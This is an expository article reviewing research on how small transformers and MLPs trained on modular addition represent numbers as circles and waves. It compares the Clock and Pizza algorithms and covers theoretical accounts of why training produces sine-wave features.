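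Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, recomputed both measures, using every combination of inputs and answer for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. The scores of networks with constant attention and ordinary attention overlapped, and neither measure always distinguished the two designs. This makes it hard to infer a network's design from the measures, but it is less of a problem for using them to test which algorithm a network learned, because a network with ordinary attention does not have to learn the Clock. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with full attention and eight times the usual width that had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern earlier in the training of a network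 with ordinary attention, and it gradually faded as training went on.

### Circles that cover the weak spots

Model A's embedding contains three more circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main three. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points to the same position. On the 12-hour dial, 10 and 4 are half a turn apart at frequency 1. At frequency 2, each hour is a step of 60°, so 4 lands at 240° and 10 lands at 600°, which is one full turn plus 240°.

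Their midpoint on the new circle is that same point, at 240°. The direction of the correct answer, 2, is opposite, at 60°, so the network only has to reverse the sign to get a sum that the main circle could not compute. For 9 + 3, both hours land at 180°, and reversing the sign gives 0°, the position of the 12.

In general, the accompanying circle adds this to the score for answer c:

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

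Here w is the step on the main circle. When the inputs are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the whole term is largest at the right answer. When they are close together, the term has the wrong sign. For 1 + 2, for example, the main circle points clearly to 3, while the accompanying circle points to 9. The two circles combined still give the right answer if the accompanying circle is weaker. If it has half the main circle's strength, the combined factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair of inputs, whereas the main circle's factor alone ranges from 1 down to 0.

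This part of the calculation needs no absolute values, because the midpoint on the doubled circle points in the direction w(a + b). It also splits into one term that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c, so a plain weighted sum can supply this correction, although it cannot do modular addition alone.

The formula for the accompanying circles explained more than 97% of the variance in Model A's scores when Zhong and colleagues isolated each of these circles in turn. With all six circles the model was 100% accurate. Even so, the trained model hardly depends on them. Deleting the three accompanying circles and leaving everything else in place reduced its accuracy only to 99.7%, while the accompanying circles alone managed 16.7%. (The 91.4% reported for three circles comes from a harsher test, which also removed every minor component of the embedding.)

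The accompanying circles seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network, deleting a similar circle at an early stage lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying circles form to correct the failures on opposite pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them once the main circles can compensate for each other's failures.

### A network without multiplication that scores like a Clock

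In other networks, the correction is still strong enough to change the pattern of the scores. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained transformers with constant attention on the same modulus. In their main example, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores and the Pizza formula explained 86%, although they had expected the scores to follow the Pizza formula.

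They traced the mismatch to a weaker second wave in the neurons. For instance, a neuron that responds mainly to frequency 12 also responds a little to frequency 24. Across 151 training runs, about 84% of neurons had their second-strongest wave at twice their main frequency. These waves contribute to the scores in the same form as an accompanying circle does, so they raise the scores where the Pizza's factor is small and make the total nearly independent of the distance between the inputs.

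To check this, Yip and colleagues used the fact that ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. When they counted only the absolute-value term, the order reversed, with the Pizza formula explaining 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%. The network was using the midpoint procedure, plus a correction that made its output resemble a Clock's. The correction may have remained because they trained their networks with a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 for Model A. That would fit the conjecture about weight decay, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

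A network's scores can therefore look like a Clock's even when its attention cannot multiply. Evidence from inside the networks makes the two algorithms even harder to distinguish. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the filled-in disc of midpoints in the inputs to the neurons of both original models, A and B. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes Model A's neurons as carrying out the same abstract procedure as a Clock network's neurons.

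## How often trained networks are readable, and whether they share one algorithm

To find out how often the two algorithms illustrated by Models A and B occur, Zhong and colleagues trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59 and sorted them automatically. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles cleanly enough to pass their test, and the researchers did not explain the rest. A second group later argued that networks of this kind share one algorithm, and that Model B, the published example of a Clock, computes midpoints much as a Pizza does.

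### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues varied the design with a setting called the attention rate, which runs from 0 (Model A's constant attention) to 1 (Model B's ordinary attention). At 0.3, each attention weight is 0.3 times the learned value plus 0.7 times a constant. They trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, first with embeddings of 128 values and then with embeddings of 32 to 512, and repeated the experiment with two, three and four layers. Most of the networks answered every held-back sum correctly, and the researchers kept only those.

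Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates mostly produced Clocks, as judged by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it moved to higher attention rates as the networks got wider. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the layers of neurons can do more with the longer lists of values in a wider network, but an attention head still sets only one number for each input position. Consistent with this, they found a Pizza in a network with full attention and eight times the usual width.

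The same pattern appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two numbers separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. Some networks fell between the two groups. The researchers suggest that such a network could run the Clock on some of its circles and the Pizza on others.

The reliability of these labels depends on the two measures. Gradient symmetricity is low in networks that multiply their inputs, but also in networks that merely treat their two inputs unequally. The sweep therefore shows that attention changes how networks behave, but it is weaker evidence that they switch from averaging to multiplying.

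### The networks that failed the circle test

Zhong and colleagues test for circles with a measure they call circularity. They take the four directions in which the embeddings vary most, find the single frequency that accounts for the largest share of the variation in each, and average the four shares. The score is 100% if the embeddings form a pure wave along each direction. They count a network as circular if it scores at least 99.5%, and Models A and B both score about 99.8%.

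By this standard, 34.31% of the one-layer transformers were circular, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line once put in a suitable order. In others, they formed something like a Lissajous curve, the looping path of a point whose coordinates follow waves of different frequencies.

The threshold is strict. A direction that contains one wave plus a second wave a tenth as tall scores 99.0%, and a network with four such directions fails. A network with two perfect circles can also fail if the circles are equally large. Nothing then determines which directions should come first, so the method may pick directions that mix a wave from one circle with a wave from the other, and each of these could score as little as 50%. A network that fails the test may therefore still be readable as a combination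 of waves. Even when a network passes, it may remain unclear how it combines them.

Quanta Magazine reported a slightly higher figure: about 40% of the algorithms were varieties of the Clock or the Pizza, and the team had not deciphered the rest. Ziming Liu, one of the researchers, said of the readable cases that "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret". Both percentages come from a sample in which most networks had partly disabled attention, so they don't estimate how often ordinary transformers are readable. A different mix of attention rates and widths would have given a different share.

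In an appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues offer an explanation for the Lissajous curves. They examined an MLP (a network of neuron layers without attention) trained to add modulo 91. The two directions in which its embeddings varied most both followed frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gave a circle. The next two directions followed frequency 8. Plotting a frequency-35 direction against a frequency-8 direction gave a Lissajous curve, although the network contained only circles.

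This accounts for the looping shapes but not for the failures, although McCracken and colleagues say that it answers all the open problems about non-circular embeddings. If each of the four directions is a clean wave, as in their example, the network passes the circularity test whatever its plots look like. The lines are even harder to explain. Evenly spaced values from lowest to highest have only about 61% of their variation in their strongest wave, so a line is not two clean waves plotted against each other.

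### Adding on several smaller dials

McCracken and colleagues wanted to defend the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks trained on the same task arrive at similar internal solutions. The Clock and the Pizza had looked like a counterexample, since networks with nearly the same design had apparently learned different algorithms for the same task. McCracken and colleagues proposed that the networks share an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

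The exact theorem works on a 12-hour clock because 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor greater than 1. For example, 10 leaves remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3 and 4, and 5 leaves remainders of 2 and 1. Adding the remainders gives 1 + 2 = 0 on a 3-hour dial and 2 + 1 = 3 on a 4-hour dial. The hours that leave 0 when divided by 3 are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the hours that leave 3 when divided by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. Only 3 is in both lists, so 10 + 5 = 3 on the 12-hour clock.

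A wave can group numbers by coset. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is a step of 120° at frequency 4, so the twelve hours share three points, and 0, 3, 6 and 9 land on the same one. At frequency 3, each hour is a step of 90°, and 3, 7 and 11 land together. A neuron that responds to one of those points in effect detects one coset.

A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way, so each number has its own point at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle. One of Model A's main circles has frequency 44, which is the same as frequency 15 in the opposite direction. Four steps of 15 make 60, one more than a full turn of 59, so numbers that differ by 4 are neighbours. A neuron that responds most strongly to 20 also responds to 16 and 24, and a little less to 12 and 28.

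If a frequency f shares no factor with the modulus n, the step between neighbours is the number d for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. An approximate coset around c consists of c and the numbers reached by taking successive steps of size d backward and forward from it, up to some limit in each direction. If f shares a factor with n, some numbers occupy the same point, and the exact cosets are a special case.

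The same step makes neurons with different frequencies comparable. If we read the values of a frequency-15 neuron in the order 0, 4, 8, 12 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, its fifteen waves become one. After this remapping, neurons from an MLP, Model A and Model B look almost identical. But McCracken and colleagues' plots hold b at 5 and vary only a. With b fixed, a product of two waves is also a single wave in a, so the plots cannot show whether a neuron receives a sum of waves or a product.

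### Why a few frequencies are enough

On the approximate version, each frequency gives its highest scores to an approximate coset around the right answer. McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic estimate of how many frequencies a network needs comes from a bound on the right answer's lead. Suppose that m frequencies are chosen at random and have equal weight, so the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every other answer by more than δm if

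m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A wrong answer that is j places off gets close to the top score only if fj/n is near a whole number for every frequency f at once. Each extra frequency makes that coincidence rarer by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers to rule out grows only in proportion to n. The number of frequencies therefore has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

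For a 50% chance of a lead of about 16% of the top score, the formula reduces to m > ln n. For the modulus 113, ln n is 4.7, so five frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies, which give a lead of 48% when weighted equally. The derivation is approximate because it replaces the cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak, and McCracken and colleagues describe the prediction as a heuristic.

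They tested it on MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999, and on transformers with constant or ordinary attention and moduli from 7 to 4,013. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies in all three designs. The exception was an MLP with a single layer of neurons and no embedding, which receives the one-hot vectors directly and used every available frequency. Adding either an embedding or a second layer of neurons greatly reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

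The exact theorem also needs at most a logarithmic number of smaller dials, and McCracken and colleagues treat this match as support for their account. But the match does little to distinguish their account from others, because any method in which each test rules out a fixed fraction of the remaining wrong answers needs a logarithmic number of tests. A guessing game in which every question halves the possibilities is one example.

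A more demanding test is whether networks prefer the frequencies that give exact cosets when the modulus has factors. McCracken and colleagues first hypothesized that networks would learn the exact theorem in these cases. In a survey of 5,000 networks that included the modulus 66 (2 × 3 × 11), every design showed some preference for such frequencies. But across 100,000 random starts with the modulus 91 (7 × 13), MLPs learned all frequencies about equally often, as they did with the prime modulus 89. This result led McCracken and colleagues to the approximate version of the theorem. They had also noticed that a network often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, alongside others without them, and that the neurons for both kinds of frequency looked alike.

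### Sums before the ReLU

The approximate theorem depends on a more specific claim about individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues define a simple neuron as one whose input, before the ReLU, has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where w is the step on the circle and φ and ψ are fixed angles called phases. This is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. If attention had already multiplied the inputs, as the Clock requires, the neurons would receive products.

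Tests of this claim covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers of neurons, using ten learning rates and a range of weight decays, with ten random starts for each combination. In each network, the neurons were replaced with wave formulas fitted to them. A combination counted as a success only if all ten networks stayed at 100% accuracy, and most combinations succeeded. Sums of this form were enough in every layer of the MLPs, but only in the first layer of the transformers, whose later layers also needed waves of a + b.

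These fits are compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that products of waves describe most neurons in the modulus-113 network, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products, so the products in the outputs are not evidence that attention multiplied anything. If a neuron receives two equally strong waves and has no constant term, a formula with waves and products of the same frequency explains about 96% of the variance in its output.

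### A disc or a doughnut

The same researchers, with two more colleagues, then asked what shape a whole group of neurons forms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues start from the case where a neuron's two phases are equal. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, the neuron's input is

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = (cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ

The brackets contain twice the midpoint's coordinates, so every neuron of this kind receives a weighted sum of those coordinates, and together the neurons encode only the midpoint's position. Plotting all the pairs of inputs produces the filled-in disc of the Pizza.

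If the two phases differ from neuron to neuron, the group has four coordinates, cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. The numbers a and b each correspond to a position on a separate circle, so the pair corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding cos A to cos B and sin A to sin B maps the torus onto the disc.

A torus avoids the Pizza's problem with opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4 on the 12-hour dial. A neuron whose phases differ by half a turn in effect moves 4 from 120° to 300°, where 10 already is. The midpoint is then on the rim at 300° instead of at the centre. Doubling that angle gives 600°, which is the same direction as 240°, and undoing the half-turn gives 60°, the position of 2. If the neurons cover enough different phase gaps, every pair of inputs has some neurons for which the midpoint is far from the centre.

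Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the disc and the torus are the only two outcomes if the neurons are simple and the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, spread over a continuous range. Equal phases give the disc, and independent phases give the torus. The theorem excludes the Clock by assumption, because its neurons receive sums rather than products. Whether trained networks meet these conditions has to be measured.

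### What the published Clock contains

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Models A and B and examined the inputs to one group of neurons in each, using the frequency-21 group in Model B. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in these inputs in both models, and the 3,481 pairs of numbers to be added formed nearly identical discs.

The 99% figure is consistent with both algorithms, because a Clock's result also needs only two directions, for the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The arrangement of the points distinguishes them better. In a Clock, all the pairs with the same answer would fall on one point, giving 59 points on a circle and none inside it, whereas in Model B the pairs spread over the disc, as midpoints do. Model B's neurons were also most active when a and b were equal and less active as they moved apart, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had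 associated with the Pizza.

To see whether Model B was unusual, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs, though the paper's main text could be read as giving 703 as the total. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two were MLPs, one that adds the two input embeddings before the neurons and one that concatenates them. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. In both transformers and the adding MLP, these pairs clustered around a = b, as equal phases produce. In the concatenating MLP, they were widely scattered.

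They also tested 100 networks of each design and depth with a topological method that detects holes in a cloud of points. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. The first layer was mostly a disc in both transformers and the adding MLP, and a torus in the side-by-side MLP. Later layers in all the designs moved towards a circle. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that placing the embeddings side by side gave radically different results from adding them, including very high distance irrelevance, and the torus may explain why.

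From these results, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice". But they still measured a difference between the two transformers. The table gives the distance between pairs of designs on three measures, where 0 means the two sets of networks have the same distribution. Values can be compared within a column but not between columns.

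| Designs compared | Inputs that activate neurons most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and adding MLP | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and adding MLP | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

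The two transformers are closer to each other than to either MLP on every measure, but on Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' scale the gap between them in gradient symmetricity still counts as very strong. These distances measure how easily one could tell two sets of networks apart, not how much the networks differ. For example, the distance between the adding MLP and constant attention is 1.273, even though the adding MLP has perfect gradient symmetry by design and Model A, which uses constant attention, scores 99.4%. The distance of 0.775 between the two transformers therefore shows that ordinary attention consistently does something that constant attention does not, but it doesn't show that the difference is large.

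An appendix reports that in networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons receive a wave of a + b on top of the simple sum. Only multiplication could have produced that wave. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinear layer. This suggests that a network like Model B mostly uses midpoints and adds a small contribution from multiplied inputs.

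That would change what Zhong and colleagues' boundary means. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two measures detect whether the neurons' phases match, not whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza. Raising the attention rate could then gradually loosen that match and strengthen the contribution from multiplication until a network crossed the boundary. The boundary would still be real, but the networks on either side of it would be more similar than one would expect from the names Clock and Pizza.

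The disc also doesn't explain why Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs. A network that relied only on midpoints should have been less accurate at some distances, as Model A was. The small contribution from multiplication might prevent this in Model B, or waves at twice the main frequency might, as Yip and colleagues found in networks with constant attention.

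The case is weaker for the modulus-113 network. The disc comes from Model B, whereas Nanda and colleagues traced products of waves in the modulus-113 network directly to two attention heads. Training conditions also differed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues set weight decay to 0.000025 for their transformers with ordinary attention, compared with 1 for the modulus-113 network and 2 for Model B, although their training method applies the setting differently. Their survey suggests that the pure Clock is rare, but it does not rule out that attention sometimes does a substantial part of the multiplication.

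### One algorithm or one description

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, that the two transformers are instances of one mechanism, with midpoint neurons in the first layer and waves of a + b in later layers and in the scores. The waves in the scores are weak evidence for this, because they appear however a network combines the inputs.

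The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem rules out little, which limits how much it adds. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but their definition sets no useful limit on the size of an approximate coset. A sine wave is positive over half the circle, so a neuron that responds to half of all the numbers qualifies, and the definition even allows an approximate coset to contain every number. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem and attribute the short proof to the power of the definition.

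McCracken and colleagues' account is therefore a more abstract description that both the Clock and the Pizza satisfy. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They write that the features can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits", and that what the circuits share is at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves. Marr's algorithmic level concerns how the system solves it. Liu called the Clock and the Pizza different algorithms because they use the sines and cosines differently, which is a claim about the algorithmic level, so both claims can be true.

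The description is informative because a network could fail to fit it. The single-layer MLP without an embedding uses far more than a logarithmic number of frequencies, and a network that had only memorised its sums would not need waves. Someone who knows the modulus can also use the description to estimate how many frequencies a new network will use. Unlike the Pizza algorithm, however, it doesn't predict which pairs of inputs will be difficult for a network.

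The disc is more clearly a discovery, because Model B's neurons could have received 59 points on a circle, as the Clock predicts, but received midpoints instead. If this holds for most transformers with ordinary attention, the Clock describes them less accurately than the Pizza, even though it is the more familiar account. The Clock passed its tests partly because so many of them examined features it shares with the Pizza, such as the circles, the few key frequencies and the waves of a + b in the scores. Those findings still hold, but the Clock's account of how the network combines the two angles is in doubt. Someone who knows the trigonometric identity can easily assume that step without checking it.

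Replacing a trained network's learned attention with constant attention would test whether it mainly uses midpoints or depends on multiplication. If it mainly uses midpoints, most answers should stay correct, and the errors should concentrate on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on its main circles. If it depends on multiplication, the errors should be much more widespread.

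## What theory says about why training produces sine waves

The Clock and the Pizza combine two numbers differently, but both start by turning them into waves. Modular addition itself is part of the reason, because adding a fixed number to a wave's input shifts the wave without changing its frequency. The rest has to do with training. Since 2023 several groups have proved results about why training should lead to waves, all for networks simpler than a transformer.

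### What a shift does to a wave

Adding a fixed number to every hour shifts the whole dial. To see the effect on a wave, it helps to combine the cosine and sine of an angle t into one complex number, cos t + i sin t, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians write this number as e^(it), and multiplying two such numbers adds their angles. If w is again the angle of one step round the circle, then

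e^(iw(x + s)) = e^(iws) × e^(iwx)

so a shift of s places multiplies every value of the wave by the same constant, e^(iws). No other lists behave this way. If moving one place along a list f always multiplies its value by some constant m, then

f(x) = m^x × f(0) and m^p = 1

because p steps lead back to the start. The only numbers whose pth power is 1 are the p evenly spaced points e^(2πik/p), and each of them gives the wave of one frequency k.

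On a four-hour dial, the wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, i, −1, −i. Shifting this list one place to the left gives i, −1, −i, 1, which is the original list multiplied by i. The same shift turns the one-hot list 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 1, which is not a multiple of the original.

Each row of the addition table is the row above it, shifted by one place. Adding a modulo 113 to a number stored as a one-hot vector means multiplying the vector by a 113 × 113 permutation matrix. If the vector is instead written as a sum of waves, the same addition just multiplies each of the 113 frequency components by its own number. Adding a and then b multiplies the component with frequency w by e^(iwa) and then by e^(iwb). Expanding that product into cosines and sines gives the two angle-addition identities that the Clock algorithm uses.

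This makes waves a natural choice, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Wang, Yao and colleagues make this point in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) about earlier work, which mostly reverse-engineered trained networks.

### A network with weights written by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the weights of a network that can do modular addition without any training. The network has one layer of neurons and no attention or embedding, so the one-hot lists for the two numbers feed straight into the neurons. Each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU.

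Every neuron has one frequency, with step w, and two random phases, φ and ψ. Its weight for the first number is cos(wa + φ), its weight for the second is cos(wb + ψ), and its weight for the candidate answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). The neuron adds two waves and squares the total. If A stands for wa + φ and B for wb + ψ, the result is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

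The useful term is cos(A + B), which comes from the product 2 cos A cos B and equals cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). Squaring a sum has produced the multiplication that the Clock needs. The output weight then turns this term into

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

The phases cancel in the first half, which is the Clock's score for answer c. They remain in the second half and in everything that comes from the other terms of the square. For example, cos 2A produces one wave with phase φ − ψ and another with phase 3φ + ψ. Across many neurons with the same frequency and different random phases, these leftover waves are out of step and average to nearly zero, while the first half is identical in every neuron.

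Gromov's formula uses every frequency. For modulus 113, the 56 cosines add up to 56 at the right answer and to −½ at each wrong one, so all the wrong answers get the same score. The cancellation is imperfect with a limited number of neurons, and accuracy rises as the layer gets wider.

Gromov then trained networks of this kind with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and they learned similar weights. In most neurons, the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the formula to multiplication and to sums of many terms, and again reported similar weights after training. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between Gromov's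 formula at frequency 11 and one neuron in a trained model.

### Replacing the square with a ReLU

Squaring makes the algebra easier, but most networks in earlier experiments used ReLU. Gromov found in numerical tests that his weights also worked with ReLU at larger widths, but he had no proof. Wang and colleagues proved that, with independent random phases, the probability that a ReLU network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

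A short calculation shows why the exact function matters so little. If the neurons apply a function g, averaging over all phases gives answer c the score

K cos(w(a + b − c))

where K is the average of g(cos A + cos B) cos(A + B) over all angles A and B. For the square, K is ½. For ReLU it is 4/(3π²), or about 0.14, so the right answer still scores highest but the signal is weaker, and more neurons are necessary to average out the rest.

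K is zero whenever g is odd, meaning g(−x) = −g(x). Adding half a turn to both angles reverses the sign of g but leaves cos(A + B) unchanged, so the contributions cancel in pairs. This fits Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which networks with squaring or ReLU activations did well on unseen sums and networks with tanh, an S-shaped odd function, did badly. Purely linear networks could hardly learn even the training sums.

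He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by changing a network's activation function after training. Their ReLU network, which adds modulo 23, stayed at 100% accuracy when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square. With x or x³ instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing among 23 answers.

### The widest lead for a given size of weights

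One explanation for why training selects sine waves over other solutions concerns the margin. The margin on a single sum is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and the network's margin is the smallest of these across the addition table. Scaling up the weights can increase this margin without limit, so Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, fixed the total size of the weights and asked which networks have the largest margin. An existing theorem links this to training by showing that, when the penalty on large weights is close to zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss also has close to the largest possible margin.

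Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers networks with Gromov's design, an odd prime modulus and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for the modulus 113. The largest margin on the full table is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

In every network that reaches it, each active neuron has waves of a single frequency, and its output phase equals the sum of its input phases. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

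Each neuron uses a single frequency because of how it contributes to the margin. Its average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each frequency adds the product of three amplitudes, two for the input weights and one for the output weights. The limit on size applies to the squares of the amplitudes. Splitting a neuron equally between two frequencies therefore divides each amplitude by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two frequencies together contribute only 71% as much as one would.

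A network with the largest possible margin needs every frequency because it must give all the wrong answers the same score. If some wrong answers scored higher than others, lowering the highest scores would increase the margin. The scores therefore have a single peak at the correct answer and are equal everywhere else, like a one-hot vector, which contains every frequency.

Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies, but the theorem does not cover it. The transformer has an embedding and attention, it trained on part of the table, and its weight decay was strong, whereas the theorem concerns a penalty that shrinks to zero. The theorem's penalty also adds up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, while ordinary weight decay adds up the squared lengths. Cubes suit a squaring network because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight.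 One neuron can therefore produce the same output as eight neurons of half the length, with the same sum of cubes. The sum of squares is twice as large for the eight, so ordinary weight decay favours fewer, larger neurons.

The prediction holds up well in networks whose design matches the theorem's. In McCracken and colleagues' survey, the only design that used every frequency was the single-layer MLP without an embedding, which is the design in the theorem. In Morwani and colleagues' own squaring networks, each neuron used almost purely one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, a neuron's main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in its input weights.

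### How a neuron ends up with one frequency

Describing the best possible network doesn't explain how training reaches it. He et al. analyzed how the weights change during training, in a network that applies the same weights to both input numbers. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. For each frequency, let α and φ be the strength and phase of its wave in the input weights, and let β and θ be the strength and phase in the output weights. The neuron works best when θ = 2φ, which is Gromov's condition with two equal input phases. The misalignment is D = 2φ − θ.

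For a squaring network with small starting weights that trains on the full table, the strengths at first grow at approximately these rates:

rate of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of β = pα² cos D

Training also shifts the two phases so that D moves towards zero, which He and colleagues call phase alignment. This happens early. If α and β start out equal, sin D has shrunk to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time β has doubled.

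The equations for each frequency don't involve the others, so all the frequencies in a neuron grow independently, but at very different speeds. Their growth rates depend on products of the strengths, so once a frequency is aligned, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its strength. At that rate, a frequency that starts 10% stronger than another becomes arbitrarily large before the other has grown elevenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably dominates.

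*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same one-frequency pattern in a network of 1,024 neurons that adds on a 3-hour dial and a 5-hour dial at once. Wang and colleagues tested the prediction directly with 50 neurons and the modulus 7, running the simplified equations and the real training from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a clear main frequency, and the equations had predicted the right one for 93% of those. Chance would have given about a third, because there are only three distinct frequencies.

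The lottery helps explain why networks that differ only in their random start have different key frequencies. It doesn't explain why a transformer ends up with only a handful of them, because the lottery takes place separately in each neuron, and in a wide layer every frequency wins in some neuron. For example, all 11 frequencies appeared among the 512 neurons of He and colleagues' modulus-23 network. Wang and colleagues add that weight decay shrinks a neuron to nothing if no frequency in it grows fast enough, but this removes neurons without directly limiting the number of frequencies.

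### Majority voting

A single neuron is unreliable at modular addition because the leftover waves in its output can outweigh the useful one. He et al. describe the network as a majority vote, in which each neuron's score contains the right answer plus an error that depends on the neuron's frequency and phase. When the phases are evenly spread, most of the errors cancel.

Two of them don't cancel if both numbers have the same weights. The wave with the phase φ − ψ in Gromov's expansion then has no phase left, and neither does its counterpart for b. The average score for answer c at one frequency becomes

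½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

which equals cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the Pizza's score with its distance factor squared, so the difficulty with opposite numbers returns. Adding up all the frequencies turns it into two false peaks, at a + a and b + b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5 on a scale where most wrong answers score −1, but 10 and 18 each score 4.75. The right answer still wins, and larger weights make its lead as decisive as necessary. With separate weights for the two numbers and independent phases, as in Gromov's formula, the false peaks disappear. These two cases correspond to the disc and the torus that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described.

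He and colleagues measured how much the vote depends on having varied frequencies and phases by building networks of 128 neurons with fixed strengths. With one frequency, the average loss was 1.64. It fell to 0.60 with two frequencies, 0.029 with four and 0.00000003 with eight. This fits the earlier estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Confining the phases to a fifth of the circle gave a loss of 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing.

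### Why circles and not a wider spread

A circle is an unusual way to arrange a classifier's outputs. Ordinary classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the output weights for different answers spread as far apart as possible. For 97 answers, this arrangement is a simplex and needs 96 dimensions, while a circle needs only two but puts neighbouring answers very close together.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain the circle as a trade-off between the loss and the weight penalty. The circle has a higher loss than the simplex but a smaller penalty. At a fixed scale of scores, the difference in loss approaches a constant as the number of answers grows, while the difference in penalty keeps growing. When a network computes its scores with two successive weight matrices, weight decay on both amounts to a penalty on the number and strength of the independent directions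 in their product. For 97 answers, this penalty is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex. Tan and colleagues calculate that the circle has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty once the penalty's coefficient exceeds about 0.003.

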